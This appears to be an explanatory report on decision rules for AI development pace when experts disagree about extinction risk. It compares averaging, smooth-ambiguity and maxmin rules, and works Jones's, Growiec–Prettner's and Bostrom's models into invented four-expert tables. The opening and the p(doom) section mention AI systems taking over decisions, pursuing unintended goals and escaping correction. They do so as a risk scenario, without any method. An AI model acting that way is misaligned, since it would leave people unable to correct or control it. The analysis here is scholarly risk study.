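# Expert disagreement about AI extinction risk: averaging the estimates or treating them as ambiguity

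## Why it matters whether experts' probabilities are averaged

Artificial intelligence may raise living standards more than electricity did, but many of the people who study or build it think it could also cause human extinction. They usually worry that developers will build a system more capable than people, that it will pursue goals its developers did not intend, and that nobody will be able to correct it in time. Many of them give a p(doom), their personal estimate of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, usually by a given date.

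These judgements differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how sceptics and worried specialists spent eight weeks on the question together in 2023. The median sceptic initially put the risk by 2100 at 0.1 percent and the median worried participant put it at 25 percent, and neither group moved far. Lack of information does not explain the gap. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in prediction contests, and the worried participants all worked on the subject.

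Suppose a planner, the economists' term for an imagined decision maker, has to choose a single pace of AI development for all of society. Fast development would bring wealth and better medicine, but sceptics put the chance of ruin at 1 in 1,000, and the other group puts it at 1 in 4. The planner could average the two figures, which gives 12.55 percent, a number that neither group believes. Or the planner could keep both figures and choose a pace that takes the disagreement itself into account. These procedures can lead to different paces even when the planner has the same goals and listens to the same experts.

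### Degrees of belief and expected utility

The annual chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, and insurers can price that risk because houses burn every year. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gives this figure in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), to contrast house fires with species-ending events, for which the record is close to empty. The probability of extinction by AI can't be estimated by counting past cases, because there are none.

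An extinction probability is therefore a degree of belief. It measures how strongly a person expects something, and it shows in the bets they would accept. The philosopher Frank Ramsey tied a probability of one third to a belief that would lead to a bet at 2 to 1. At that probability, risking one dollar to win two breaks even on average. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) illustrates the idea with a cricket match in which the captains roll a die to decide who bats first, with Australia batting first on an ace and England otherwise. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had held that the only honest answer to "who will bat first?" was that we do not know. Ellsberg replied that most people would happily bet on England and give good odds. A prior is a belief held before further evidence arrives, and a person revises it in response to that evidence.

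Beliefs of this kind guide choice through expected utility. The decision maker gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it would be, then multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose, for illustration, that slow development has a certain utility of 100, while fast development has a utility of 120 if humanity survives and zero if it does not. The median sceptic puts the probability of extinction at 0.1 percent, so fast development has an expected utility of 119.9 and the sceptic chooses it. The median worried participant puts it at 25 percent, which gives fast development 90, and chooses slow development. The two options tie at an extinction probability of 16.7 percent. A planner who uses the average of the two probabilities, 12.55 percent, gets 104.9 for fast development and chooses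 it, as the sceptic does.

### Ellsberg's urns

Averaging implicitly assumes that a probability computed from experts who disagree should be treated like the probability of rolling a six. The economist Frank Knight rejected a similar assumption in 1921, when he distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. His distinction stayed vague until Daniel Ellsberg, then a research fellow at Harvard University, found a simple choice that illustrates it.

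Ellsberg asked people about bets on two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. A bettor names a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches and nothing otherwise. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, whichever urn they draw from. Ellsberg then asked which urn they would rather draw from when betting on red, and most chose Urn II. Most also chose Urn II when betting on black.

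No single probability of red in Urn I fits both of this person's preferences. If it is 40 percent, a bet on red is worth $40 on average from Urn I and $50 from Urn II, which fits the first preference. But black then has a probability of 60 percent, so a bet on black from Urn I is worth $60, and the person should prefer Urn I for that bet. If red has a probability of 60 percent, the person should prefer Urn I for the bet on red. At exactly 50 percent, all the bets are worth $50 and there is no reason to prefer either urn. To prefer Urn II both times, a person would need to put both red and black in Urn I below one half, but the two probabilities must add up to one. The small minority who prefer Urn I both times face the same contradiction, because they would need to put both above one half. Replacing dollars with utilities does not help, because every bet has the same two prizes.

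So no single probability fits the usual pattern of choices. Knight had considered an almost identical pair of urns and concluded that someone who didn't know the proportions would have to act as though the chances were equal. Ellsberg's respondents did not act that way, and drawing a small sample with equal numbers of red and black balls barely changed their answers. His evidence was informal, since he had put the question to colleagues, but a similar experiment by John Chipman had the same result. The choices are also hard to dismiss as mistakes, because several respondents thought them over and kept them, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms they violate and whose theory is still disputed.

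If you can choose the colour as well as the urn, you can avoid the ambiguity of Urn I by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on. You then win with probability one half whatever the urn contains, because a bet on black wins exactly when a bet on red loses. Howard Raiffa had let some of his students bet on these terms. A planner worried about extinction can't do the same, because no one would be left to collect on a bet that pays out if humanity goes extinct.

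### From urns to experts

Ellsberg called the condition of Urn I ambiguity. Under risk, as with Urn II, the decision maker knows the probability, whereas under ambiguity several probabilities look reasonable and the decision maker has little confidence in any one of them. Ellsberg wrote that ambiguity could be high even where information was plentiful, if opinion conflicted, and that an observer could often spot it by noticing that people's expectations differed widely. He included the results of research and development among his examples of matters likely to appear ambiguous.

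Later work supports his view of the role of disagreement. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), a theoretical paper on combining opinions, cites studies by Cabantous in 2007 and by Baillon and colleagues in 2012 as evidence that decision makers perceive ambiguity when experts disagree. But a decision maker who perceives ambiguity may not dislike it. The same paper describes one who suspects that the most pessimistic expert is too pessimistic and therefore leans towards the ambiguous option. A planner who thinks the 25 percent group has talked itself into overestimating the risk might reason the same way, so disagreement alone need not lead to caution.

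*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) describes ambiguity as a continuum. A probability somewhere between 1.99 and 2 percent is practically a known risk, while one somewhere between 1 and 99 percent is close to complete ignorance. The range between the two AI groups' estimates, 0.1 to 25 percent, falls between these extremes. It rules out near-certain extinction but includes everything from a remote risk to one greater than the 1 in 6 chance of death in Russian roulette.

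Climate economists faced this problem earlier. Published studies give conflicting distributions for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. In *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) argue against merging them into a single distribution, because the spread is a sign of how poor the knowledge is. A planner who recognizes this and dislikes it, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did, has beliefs that one distribution cannot describe. A strict follower of Savage would reply that the dislike is a mistake and that a rational planner merges the distributions anyway. Whether to average experts' estimates of AI extinction risk depends on the same dispute.

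### Three ways to proceed

A planner can pool the experts' probabilities into one, for instance by averaging them, and then maximise expected utility as though that number were a known risk. The spread of the estimates then doesn't affect the decision. With a simple average, estimates of 0.1 and 25 percent lead to the same pace of AI development as two estimates of 12.55 percent.

Under the smooth ambiguity rule, a planner calculates the expected utility of each policy under each expert's probability, then averages the results with extra weight on the bad ones. The size of the extra weight is called ambiguity aversion. When it is zero, the rule gives the same answer as averaging the probabilities, and when it is extremely high, only each policy's worst result counts.

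A planner can also follow the maxmin rule and judge each policy by its expected utility under the least favourable probability in the set. With the two groups above, that planner acts as the worried group would, and the sceptics' 0.1 percent has no influence.

The rules give different results in the invented example. Averaging puts fast development ahead, 104.9 to 100, while the maxmin rule puts it behind, 90 to 100. The smooth rule puts it ahead if ambiguity aversion is mild and behind if the aversion is strong enough. In his lecture, Leigh warns against abandoning cost–benefit reasoning because the probabilities are hard to pin down. None of the three rules does this, since all of them still rest on expected utility.

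Sometimes the choice of rule makes no difference. If successful fast development had a utility of 150 instead of 120, the break-even extinction probability would be 33 percent, above even the worried group's figure, and every rule would favour speed. If the utility were only 100.05, even the sceptics would go slowly. Regulators use this kind of reasoning, which Sunstein calls breakeven analysis. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having, whatever the probabilities within that range. Averaging the experts' estimates can change the decision only when the break-even point lies between them, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement when the estimates range from 0.1 to 25 percent. Growiec and Prettner (2025) take a similar approach to AI in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask how high an extinction probability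 a planner would tolerate, without predicting the probability itself.

### What "development speed" means

Economists and philosophers who model the pace of AI do not all define pace the same way. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) has a planner choose the number of years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by, say, 10 percent and carries a fixed chance of ending the world. T is an amount of development rather than a speed, since in the simplest version of the model all the growth and danger arrive at once. Jones says his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up", and he does not aim for an exact answer.

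Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats how fast to develop superintelligence as a choice of launch date. He starts with a yes-or-no choice. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 with it because medicine would stop ageing. Launching at once would then lengthen their expected lives as long as the chance of annihilation is below about 97 percent. He then lets the planner wait. Safety research lowers the risk in the meantime, but people go on dying of ordinary causes, and the best launch date balances the two. The 97 percent threshold depends on counting only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which counted future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

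Speed can also mean how fast a technology is allowed to scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who caps how far a firm may expand a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as information comes in. Some of that information comes from using the technology, which is irreversible, and some comes from waiting. They show that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee. But their worst case covers what the firm might learn and want, not rival extinction probabilities, so the result does not by itself support the maxmin rule for disagreeing experts.

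Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers limiting the hazard instead of scale. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. One proposal for AI companies would set the ceiling at 1 percent a month, which adds up to about 11 percent over a year. Gan also shows why slower development may not be safer. Part of the danger comes from each step to a stronger model, and part from each month that a dangerous model is in use. Taking the same steps over a longer period leaves the first part unchanged and increases the second. Like Jones's, the numbers are illustrative, and they are a forecasting group's judgements, not measurements.

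The following sections compare the rules using a worked example with the same four experts and the same growth model each time. It measures development by run length, T, the number of years of fast AI development that the planner accepts. The example is this reference's own stylised calculation; no published paper seems to work through the problem for AI from a set of experts' probabilities to a recommended pace. Its run lengths are not estimates of how many years of fast development any government or company should allow.

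## How an extinction probability becomes a recommended amount of AI development

A 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone isn't enough information for a planner to decide how much AI development to allow. The decision also depends on what people gain if they survive, and on how the planner weighs making lives richer against losing them. Models by economists and philosophers combine these factors in different ways, and the same probability can justify decades of fast development in one model and none in another.

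### Jones's stopping rule

The worked example rests on the simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, because it turns a hazard into a run length in a few lines of algebra. Jones starts with people who each consume c₀ a year. Running an advanced AI raises their consumption at a rate g, so after T years each person consumes

c = c₀e^(gT)

where e is about 2.718, the base for continuous compound growth. If g is 10 percent, consumption doubles roughly every seven years. The AI also carries a hazard of δ a year, so the probability that humanity survives T years is

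S(T) = e^(−δT)

With a hazard of 1 percent, for example, humanity has a 90.5 percent chance of surviving ten years. Because growth and danger arrive all at once, survivors consume c every year for ever. Death has a utility of zero. If N people live at any time and the planner discounts the future at a rate ρ, expected utility is

EU = e^(−δT) × u(c) × N/ρ

N and ρ multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best T. A larger population, or a planner who cares more about the distant future, raises the gain from growth and the loss from extinction in the same proportion.

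Now suppose the AI has been running for a while and the planner considers one more year. With probability δ that year ends the world and costs each person u(c). The year also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c), the marginal utility. The extra year is worth having as long as δu(c) is less than g × c × u′(c). Rearranging gives the condition

u(c) / (u′(c)c) < g/δ

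The left side is v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The planner should therefore stop when v(c) = g/δ.

Economists can estimate v from the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people give up to reduce small risks of dying. A typical American figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

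If AI adds 10 percent a year and carries a hazard of 1 percent, g/δ is 10. The planner starts the AI because v, the value of a year of life relative to consumption, is 6 today. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and extra consumption becomes worth less, so v rises, and the planner stops the AI when v reaches 10. At a hazard of 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never starts.

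How long v takes to climb from 6 to 10 depends on the shape of the utility function. Economists describe the shape with a number, γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones's results for 10 percent growth are:

| γ | Run length at 1% hazard | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk | Run length at 2% hazard |
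|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

With log utility and a 1 percent hazard, the planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption, about the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today. Doubling the hazard to 2 percent cuts the time the planner would run AI from 40 years to zero. Jones says the range of uncertainty about the hazard surely includes both figures. Experts whose estimates differ by a factor of two can therefore disagree completely about what to do, and real experts' estimates differ by much more.

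### Why a ceiling on utility matters

The worked example uses γ = 2. If today's consumption is set to 1 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, Jones's utility function becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Utility today is 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, doubling again raises it to 6.75, and it stays below 7 however much consumption grows.

If life today is worth 6, extinction is worth 0, and utility has a ceiling of 7, then infinite wealth is worth only one sixth more than life today. A planner would accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction to get it, because a 6/7 chance of 7 is worth the same as a certain 6. Log utility has no ceiling, so a planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite wealth.

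Jones confirms this in a richer model, where the planner decides once whether to adopt AI and all the extinction risk comes at that moment. Without AI, consumption still grows at 2 percent a year, so the planner has more to lose. Moving from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption hardly changes the decision. When γ is 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent if AI brings 10 percent growth, and 7.1 percent if it brings infinite consumption at once. When γ is 3, the figures are 1.9 and 2.6 percent.

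Jones finds the log result unappealing, and much of economics assumes a γ above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* also prefers a value above 1, citing estimates of individual risk aversion. But these estimates come from people at today's consumption levels. Nobody has observed how much people value a hundredfold rise in consumption, so the ceiling on utility is an extrapolation, and the models' cautious results depend on it.

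### The exception for longer lives

Longer life avoids the ceiling on utility from consumption, because an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, while extra consumption in a given year has diminishing returns. Jones describes gains in life expectancy as being "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change the chance of being alive.

The size of the effect is easy to check. Jones assumes that 1 percent of people die each year without AI, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and he discounts the future at 1 percent a year, net of births. When γ is 2, the value of a future with mortality m and growth g is proportional to

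7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

The first term is the value of living at maximum utility, and the second is the shortfall while people are below it. Without AI the value is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With AI that raises growth to 10 percent and leaves mortality unchanged, it is 341.7. The planner is indifferent when the chance of survival times 341.7 equals 325, which yields the 4.9 percent acceptable risk given above. If AI also halves mortality, so that people live 200 years on average, the value rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29 percent. When γ is 3, halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 1.9 to 26.5 percent.

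This effect is stronger when future generations count for more. Jones considers an AI that brings infinite consumption at once, and lowers the discount rate until future generations get nearly full weight. With γ at 2 and no change in mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all those future people would live longer too.

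The 91 percent figure assumes the choice is between adopting AI now and never adopting it. A patient planner who could have the same medical advances later at lower risk would have a strong reason to wait, and Jones notes that his model omits delay and safety investment. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause.

### Four experts and their own best run lengths

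The worked example puts four invented experts into Jones's simple model. They agree that fast development brings 10 percent growth and that u(c) = 7 − 1/c, and they disagree only about the hazard. With this utility function v(c) = 7c − 1, so the planner stops when consumption reaches

c* = (g/δ + 1)/7

and the run length is T = ln(c*)/g, where ln is the natural logarithm. For an expert with a hazard of 0.01 percent, g/δ is 1,000 and c* is 143. The natural logarithm of 143 is 4.96, which gives 49.6 years. The table is this reference's own calculation.

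| Expert | Hazard per year | Extinction probability over ten years | Best run length | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk over the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.01% | 0.1% | 49.6 years | 143 | 0.5% |
| Moderate | 0.1% | 1% | 26.7 years | 14.4 | 2.6% |
| Concerned expert | 0.3% | 3% | 15.9 years | 4.9 | 4.7% |
| Pessimist | 3% | 26% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The pessimist stops at once because g/δ is 3.3, below today's value of 6. The cutoff for starting is a hazard of 1.67 percent a year, or an extinction probability of about 15 percent over ten years. Below that cutoff, the run length changes slowly with the hazard. The sceptic's hazard is a tenth of the moderate's, but the run is only 23 years longer. In this model, no hazard justifies a total extinction risk above about 5.4 percent.

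Running AI for too long also loses much more expected utility than stopping too early. By the sceptic's own probabilities, the ideal run has an expected utility of 6.96, the moderate's shorter run has 6.91, and stopping at once has 6, about 14 percent below the best achievable value. By the pessimist's probabilities, stopping at once has an expected utility of 6, the concerned expert's 15.9-year run has 4.2, and the sceptic's 49.6-year run has 1.6. The losses differ because wealth can raise utility by at most a sixth above today's level, while extinction reduces it to zero.

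The run lengths also depend on assumptions the experts share. With log utility, the sceptic would run the AI for 9,940 years and accept a 63 percent chance of extinction over that time, so log utility is a poor basis for the example. With γ at 3, the run lengths fall to 25.2, 13.7, 8.2 and 0 years. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. If the planner acted for people who consume half the American average, even the pessimist's hazard would justify about two years of fast development.

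These four experts match real forecasters only loosely. Their lowest and highest ten-year probabilities, 0.1 and 26 percent, resemble the medians of the sceptics and worried specialists in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, but those groups were forecasting to 2100. According to Growiec and Prettner, a published p(doom) typically refers to the whole of the 21st century. A 25 percent risk spread evenly over 77 years is a hazard of about 0.37 percent a year, close to the concerned expert's, and gives a run of about 14 years. The same risk concentrated in ten years of fast development gives a run of zero. Spreading the real sceptics' 0.1 percent over 77 years would lengthen the sceptic's run from 50 to 70 years.

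A forecaster may also give a low figure because they doubt that powerful AI will arrive at all. Growiec and Prettner split p(doom) into four probabilities: that AI able to outdo people at every economically valuable task arrives, that it takes over decision-making, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that its goals start out right but later go wrong and nobody can correct them. To reproduce a superforecaster figure of 0.38 percent, they use 20 percent for arrival and 10 percent for each of the others, which makes the chance of doom 19 percent once AI has taken over. They chose these numbers for illustration and don't attribute them to the forecasters. But a planner deciding whether to develop AI fast needs the probability of extinction given fast development, which could be much higher than a p(doom) of 0.38 percent.

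### Tolerable risk as a yes-or-no test

Growiec and Prettner calculate the tolerable extinction risk by comparing a world without an AI takeover, growing at 1.75 percent a year, with a gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently brings much faster growth. In their preferred case, with 30 percent growth under AI, a 3 percent discount rate and risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts the gamble only if the extinction probability is below 0.28 percent. With log utility, the limit is 45 percent. The sceptic's ten-year probability is below 0.28 percent and the other three are above it, but all four are below 45 percent.

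The 0.28 percent is far below the 4.9 percent that Jones finds, even though his model has higher risk aversion and slower growth, which should make its planner more cautious. The figures differ because *The Economics of p(doom)* puts a much higher value on being alive. Its utility reaches zero when consumption falls to a subsistence level of 1, and its results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 on that scale. If today's consumption is about $47,000 a year, a person could subsist on a dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

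Replacing Growiec and Prettner's value of 430 with Jones's 6, while keeping their growth, discount rate and risk aversion, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, by this report's calculation. Growiec and Prettner could answer that humanity's survival is worth more than people's private choices about small risks imply, but they don't defend 430 in that way. Their very low limit is therefore weaker evidence for caution than it looks.

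They also consider dangers that arrive late. With the same preferred settings, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came no sooner than 196 years after the takeover. But if the hazard keeps rising as consumption grows, the planner never develops the AI. Jones's constant hazard falls between these cases, and nobody knows which is closest to the truth. Other research, including a 2025 paper by Jones, is about how much to spend on reducing the risk.

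### Counting years of life

Bostrom's 97 percent threshold assumes that people have an average of 40 years of life left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. A launch at extinction probability x then adds expected years of life if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40. If successful AI gave people only 20 extra years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would drop to 33 percent. All four experts' ten-year probabilities are below both thresholds.

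A planner who can delay the launch has to weigh the safety gained against the deaths during the delay, about 2.5 percent of the people now alive each year. If the risk of a launch starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, a year's wait removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But the 2.5 percent who die that year miss a launch that had an 80 percent chance of saving them, a loss of about 2 points. The gain and loss nearly balance, and the best delay is only 8.1 months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, a year's wait gains about 5 points and loses little more than 1, so the best delay is 9.4 years.

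In both cases, the best choice in this model is to launch once the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 percent, because more people now alive would die during a longer wait than the lower risk would save. Bostrom also tries a version that discounts the future, makes life after AI twice as good and gives diminishing value to extra years. In that version, if the risk starts at 50 percent or more and falls by a tenth each year, the planner still launches at a risk of 21 or 22 percent.

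Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best delay. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the planner launches at once if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, since waiting achieves little. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, but 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent, because the work is soon done. Discounting the future at 3 percent a year lengthens many delays, since the centuries of extra life then count for less. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the planner then waits 29 years instead of launching at once.

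Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system with human-level general ability, because they can then study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before wide deployment, often for months and sometimes for a few years. He adds that nobody controls the timing this precisely and that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to less careful countries.

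The next table, also calculated for this report, applies each method to the estimates of the four experts. Every row except the top one simplifies further by treating the experts' ten-year probabilities as the risk of a single launch.

| Method | Sceptic | Moderate | Concerned expert | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, run length | 49.6 years | 26.7 years | 15.9 years | 0 |
| Jones, single decision, γ = 2 | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | Don't adopt |
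| Jones, single decision, AI halves mortality | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1.5 | Adopt | Don't adopt | Don't adopt | Don't adopt |
| Growiec and Prettner, log utility | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Bostrom, now or never | Launch | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| Bostrom, risk falls by a tenth each year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait about 3 years |

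Only the sceptic gets much the same recommendation from every method. The pessimist's ranges from no development to an immediate launch, even though the extinction probability is 26 percent in every case. The choice between averaging and ambiguity rules therefore matters little until a planner has decided what counts as a benefit.

### Who the planner counts

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today and leave future generations for later work. Häggström calls this a way to escape responsibility for a reckless conclusion, and argues that an author is responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

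Counting only people now alive has a large effect on the numbers. Delay does them great harm, since many of them die before the launch. It does very little harm to future people, who would have the medicine from birth if the launch succeeded, whereas extinction means that they never live. Bostrom's earlier work counted future people, so it could favour very long delays. Jones's simple model also includes them, but they don't alter his run lengths because everyone gains from growth and loses from extinction in the same proportion. His planner cannot wait for a safer AI.

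Jones admits to a related weakness. His planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones says this view could justify more caution. Growiec and Prettner give one reason to think it is worse, which is that a population can replace the people it loses but can't recover from extinction.

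Häggström also doubts that people want the trade-off in Bostrom's model. He expects most would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, but this is a guess, as he offers no survey. Bostrom does allow for caution about gambling with length of life, noting that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He also finds that people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, because the young want their grandparents to live to see the launch and the old want their grandchildren to have a safer one. That calculation again leaves out anyone not yet born.

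Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A better estimate of the risk would not answer this objection. It applies equally to Jones's planner, who chooses a run length for everyone without asking them.

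## Averaging the experts into a single probability

After deciding what counts as a benefit and whose lives to count, a planner still needs a hazard rate. Each of the four experts in the worked example gives a different one, and the implied ten-year extinction probabilities range from 0.1 to 26 percent. Several formulas can pool such estimates into one number, but their results for these four experts differ by a factor of four.

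### The formulas

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights add up to one. If all four experts get equal weight, the ten-year extinction probability is 7.5 percent.

Choosing unequal weights is difficult. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, discuss basing them on past performance, but object that someone who forecast well in the past may not do so again. The planner may also have to combine the forecasts before anyone knows who was right, which is always the case with extinction. Carvalho and Larson's own method gives an opinion less weight the further it lies from the others. For three forecasts of 90, 5 and 20 percent, it yields about 32 percent, compared with a simple average of 38. On the AI panel, such a method would give the pessimist less weight just for disagreeing with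 the rest, which helps only if the rest are right.

The median is the middle estimate, or the midpoint of the middle two when the number of experts is even. Here the middle two are the moderate's 1 percent and the concerned expert's 3 percent, so the median is 2 percent.

The logarithmic pool multiplies where the linear pool adds. For each possible outcome, the planner raises every expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results together, then rescales so that the outcomes add up to one. When there are only two outcomes, such as extinction and survival, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3. With equal weights,

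pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The panel's odds are 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0305 and 0.3499. The fourth root of their product is 0.0181, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8 percent. Dempster's and Yager's rules also combine experts' judgments, but they use degrees of support that need not add up to one, and they belong with the methods that keep several probabilities.

### Splitting an event into parts

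In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew list conditions that a pooling formula might meet, and no formula for a single pooled probability meets them all. One condition is that the group's probability for an event should depend only on the probabilities its members give that event. It should make no difference whether the planner asks about extinction as a whole or asks about each way it could happen and adds up the answers. A formula that meets this condition and also keeps any probability on which everyone agrees must be a linear pool.

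*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives an example in which averaging log odds produces probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Exactly one of three events must happen. One expert gives them probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 percent, another gives 25, 50 and 25, and a third gives 25, 25 and 50. The estimates are symmetrical, so each event should get one third, which is what the linear pool (the plain average of the probabilities) gives. Averaging the log odds of each event separately, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives each event 32.5 percent, for a total of about 97 percent. The median does worse, giving each event 25 percent, for a total of 75 percent.

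The logarithmic pool rescales the probabilities so that they total 100 percent, but the result then depends on how the planner lists the outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two forecasters who both put the chance of a dry day at 50 percent but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. The pooled chance of a dry day stays at 50 percent if the planner lists only "rain" and "no rain", but rises to 52 percent if heavy and light rain are listed separately.

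The effect can be larger for extinction. Suppose two experts both put extinction by AI at 10 percent. One assigns 9 percentage points to loss of control of an AI system and 1 to deliberate misuse, and the other does the reverse. Logarithmic pooling over loss of control, misuse and survival gives a total extinction probability of 6.25 percent. The planner can therefore lower the estimated risk by more than a third just by asking the experts for this breakdown. Linear pooling gives 10 percent with or without it.

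### Learning before or after pooling

The logarithmic pool has an advantage when new evidence arrives. The planner can update the pooled probability, or let each expert update and then pool the new opinions. The logarithmic pool gives the same answer either way, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. The linear pool lacks this property unless one expert has all the weight. The experts' median probabilities for several outcomes may not add up to one, so there may be no coherent distribution to update.

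The linear pool can give different results depending on whether experts' opinions are pooled before or after updating on evidence, but an example in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* suggests that this isn't a fault. Alice gives a 90 percent chance of no disease outbreak and a 10 percent chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Then an outbreak occurs. Alice is now certain that it is mild and Bob is still certain that it is severe, so a planner who pools their new opinions with equal weight puts the chance of a mild outbreak at one half. A planner who had pooled their original opinions with equal weight and then updated would put it at 1 in 11, because Alice lost credibility when the outbreak she had thought improbable occurred.

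Elkin and Pettigrew make the same argument with a horse race, and cite a theorem by Howard Raiffa that gives the size of the correction. If the planner updates a linear pool on new evidence, each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability the expert gave that evidence. Alice's weight falls from one half to 1 in 11 because she gave the outbreak a tenth of the probability Bob did. The rule also applies to the AI panel, where the evidence is that humanity is still alive.

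### The falling pooled hazard

Each of the four experts believes in a constant hazard, but a planner who pools them linearly should not. Suppose the planner thinks that one of the four is right, with a probability of one quarter each. The chance of surviving T years of fast development is then the average of the four survival curves:

S(T) = ¼ × (e^(−0.0001T) + e^(−0.001T) + e^(−0.003T) + e^(−0.03T))

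The pooled hazard, h(T), is the rate at which this curve falls, divided by its height:

h(T) = (sum of δᵢe^(−δᵢT)) / (sum of e^(−δᵢT))

The pooled hazard is an average of the four experts' hazards, with each expert weighted in proportion to the probability of survival they predicted, as in Raiffa's theorem. The weights start out equal, so the pooled hazard is at first the plain average, 0.85 percent a year. After ten years, the sceptic, who gave survival a probability of 99.9 percent, has a weight of 27 percent, and the pessimist, who gave it 74 percent, has a weight of 20 percent. The pooled hazard is then 0.71 percent a year, and it would fall to 0.34 percent after 50 years and 0.18 percent after 100.

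The pooled hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the experts' hazards under their current weights. It would stay constant if the experts agreed, and it falls faster the more they disagree. The planner needs no new research to account for this decline and can decide at the outset how long to run development, because a later year of development happens only if humanity has survived the earlier ones.

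Under the stopping rule, the planner should stop when the value of a year of life, 7c − 1, equals growth divided by the hazard:

7e^(0.1T) − 1 = 0.1/h(T)

The solution is to stop after 7.2 years. A planner who instead holds the hazard at its starting average of 0.85 percent stops after 6.0 years. So does a planner who asks the experts again every year and weights them equally each time, because the experts never change their estimates. That planner ignores the evidence that each year of survival provides against the pessimist, and in this example loses a little over a year of development.

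The table shows the results, which were calculated for this report. In the last column, every run is evaluated using the linearly pooled survival curve, under which stopping at once has an expected utility of 6.

| How the planner combines the experts | Ten-year extinction probability | Run length | Expected utility by the linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hazard, held constant | 8.2% | 6.0 years | 6.15 |
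| Linear pool, converted to a constant hazard | 7.5% | 6.8 years | 6.15 |
| Linear pool of the survival curves | 7.5% | 7.2 years | 6.15 |
| Median, converted to a constant hazard | 2.0% | 20 years | 5.96 |
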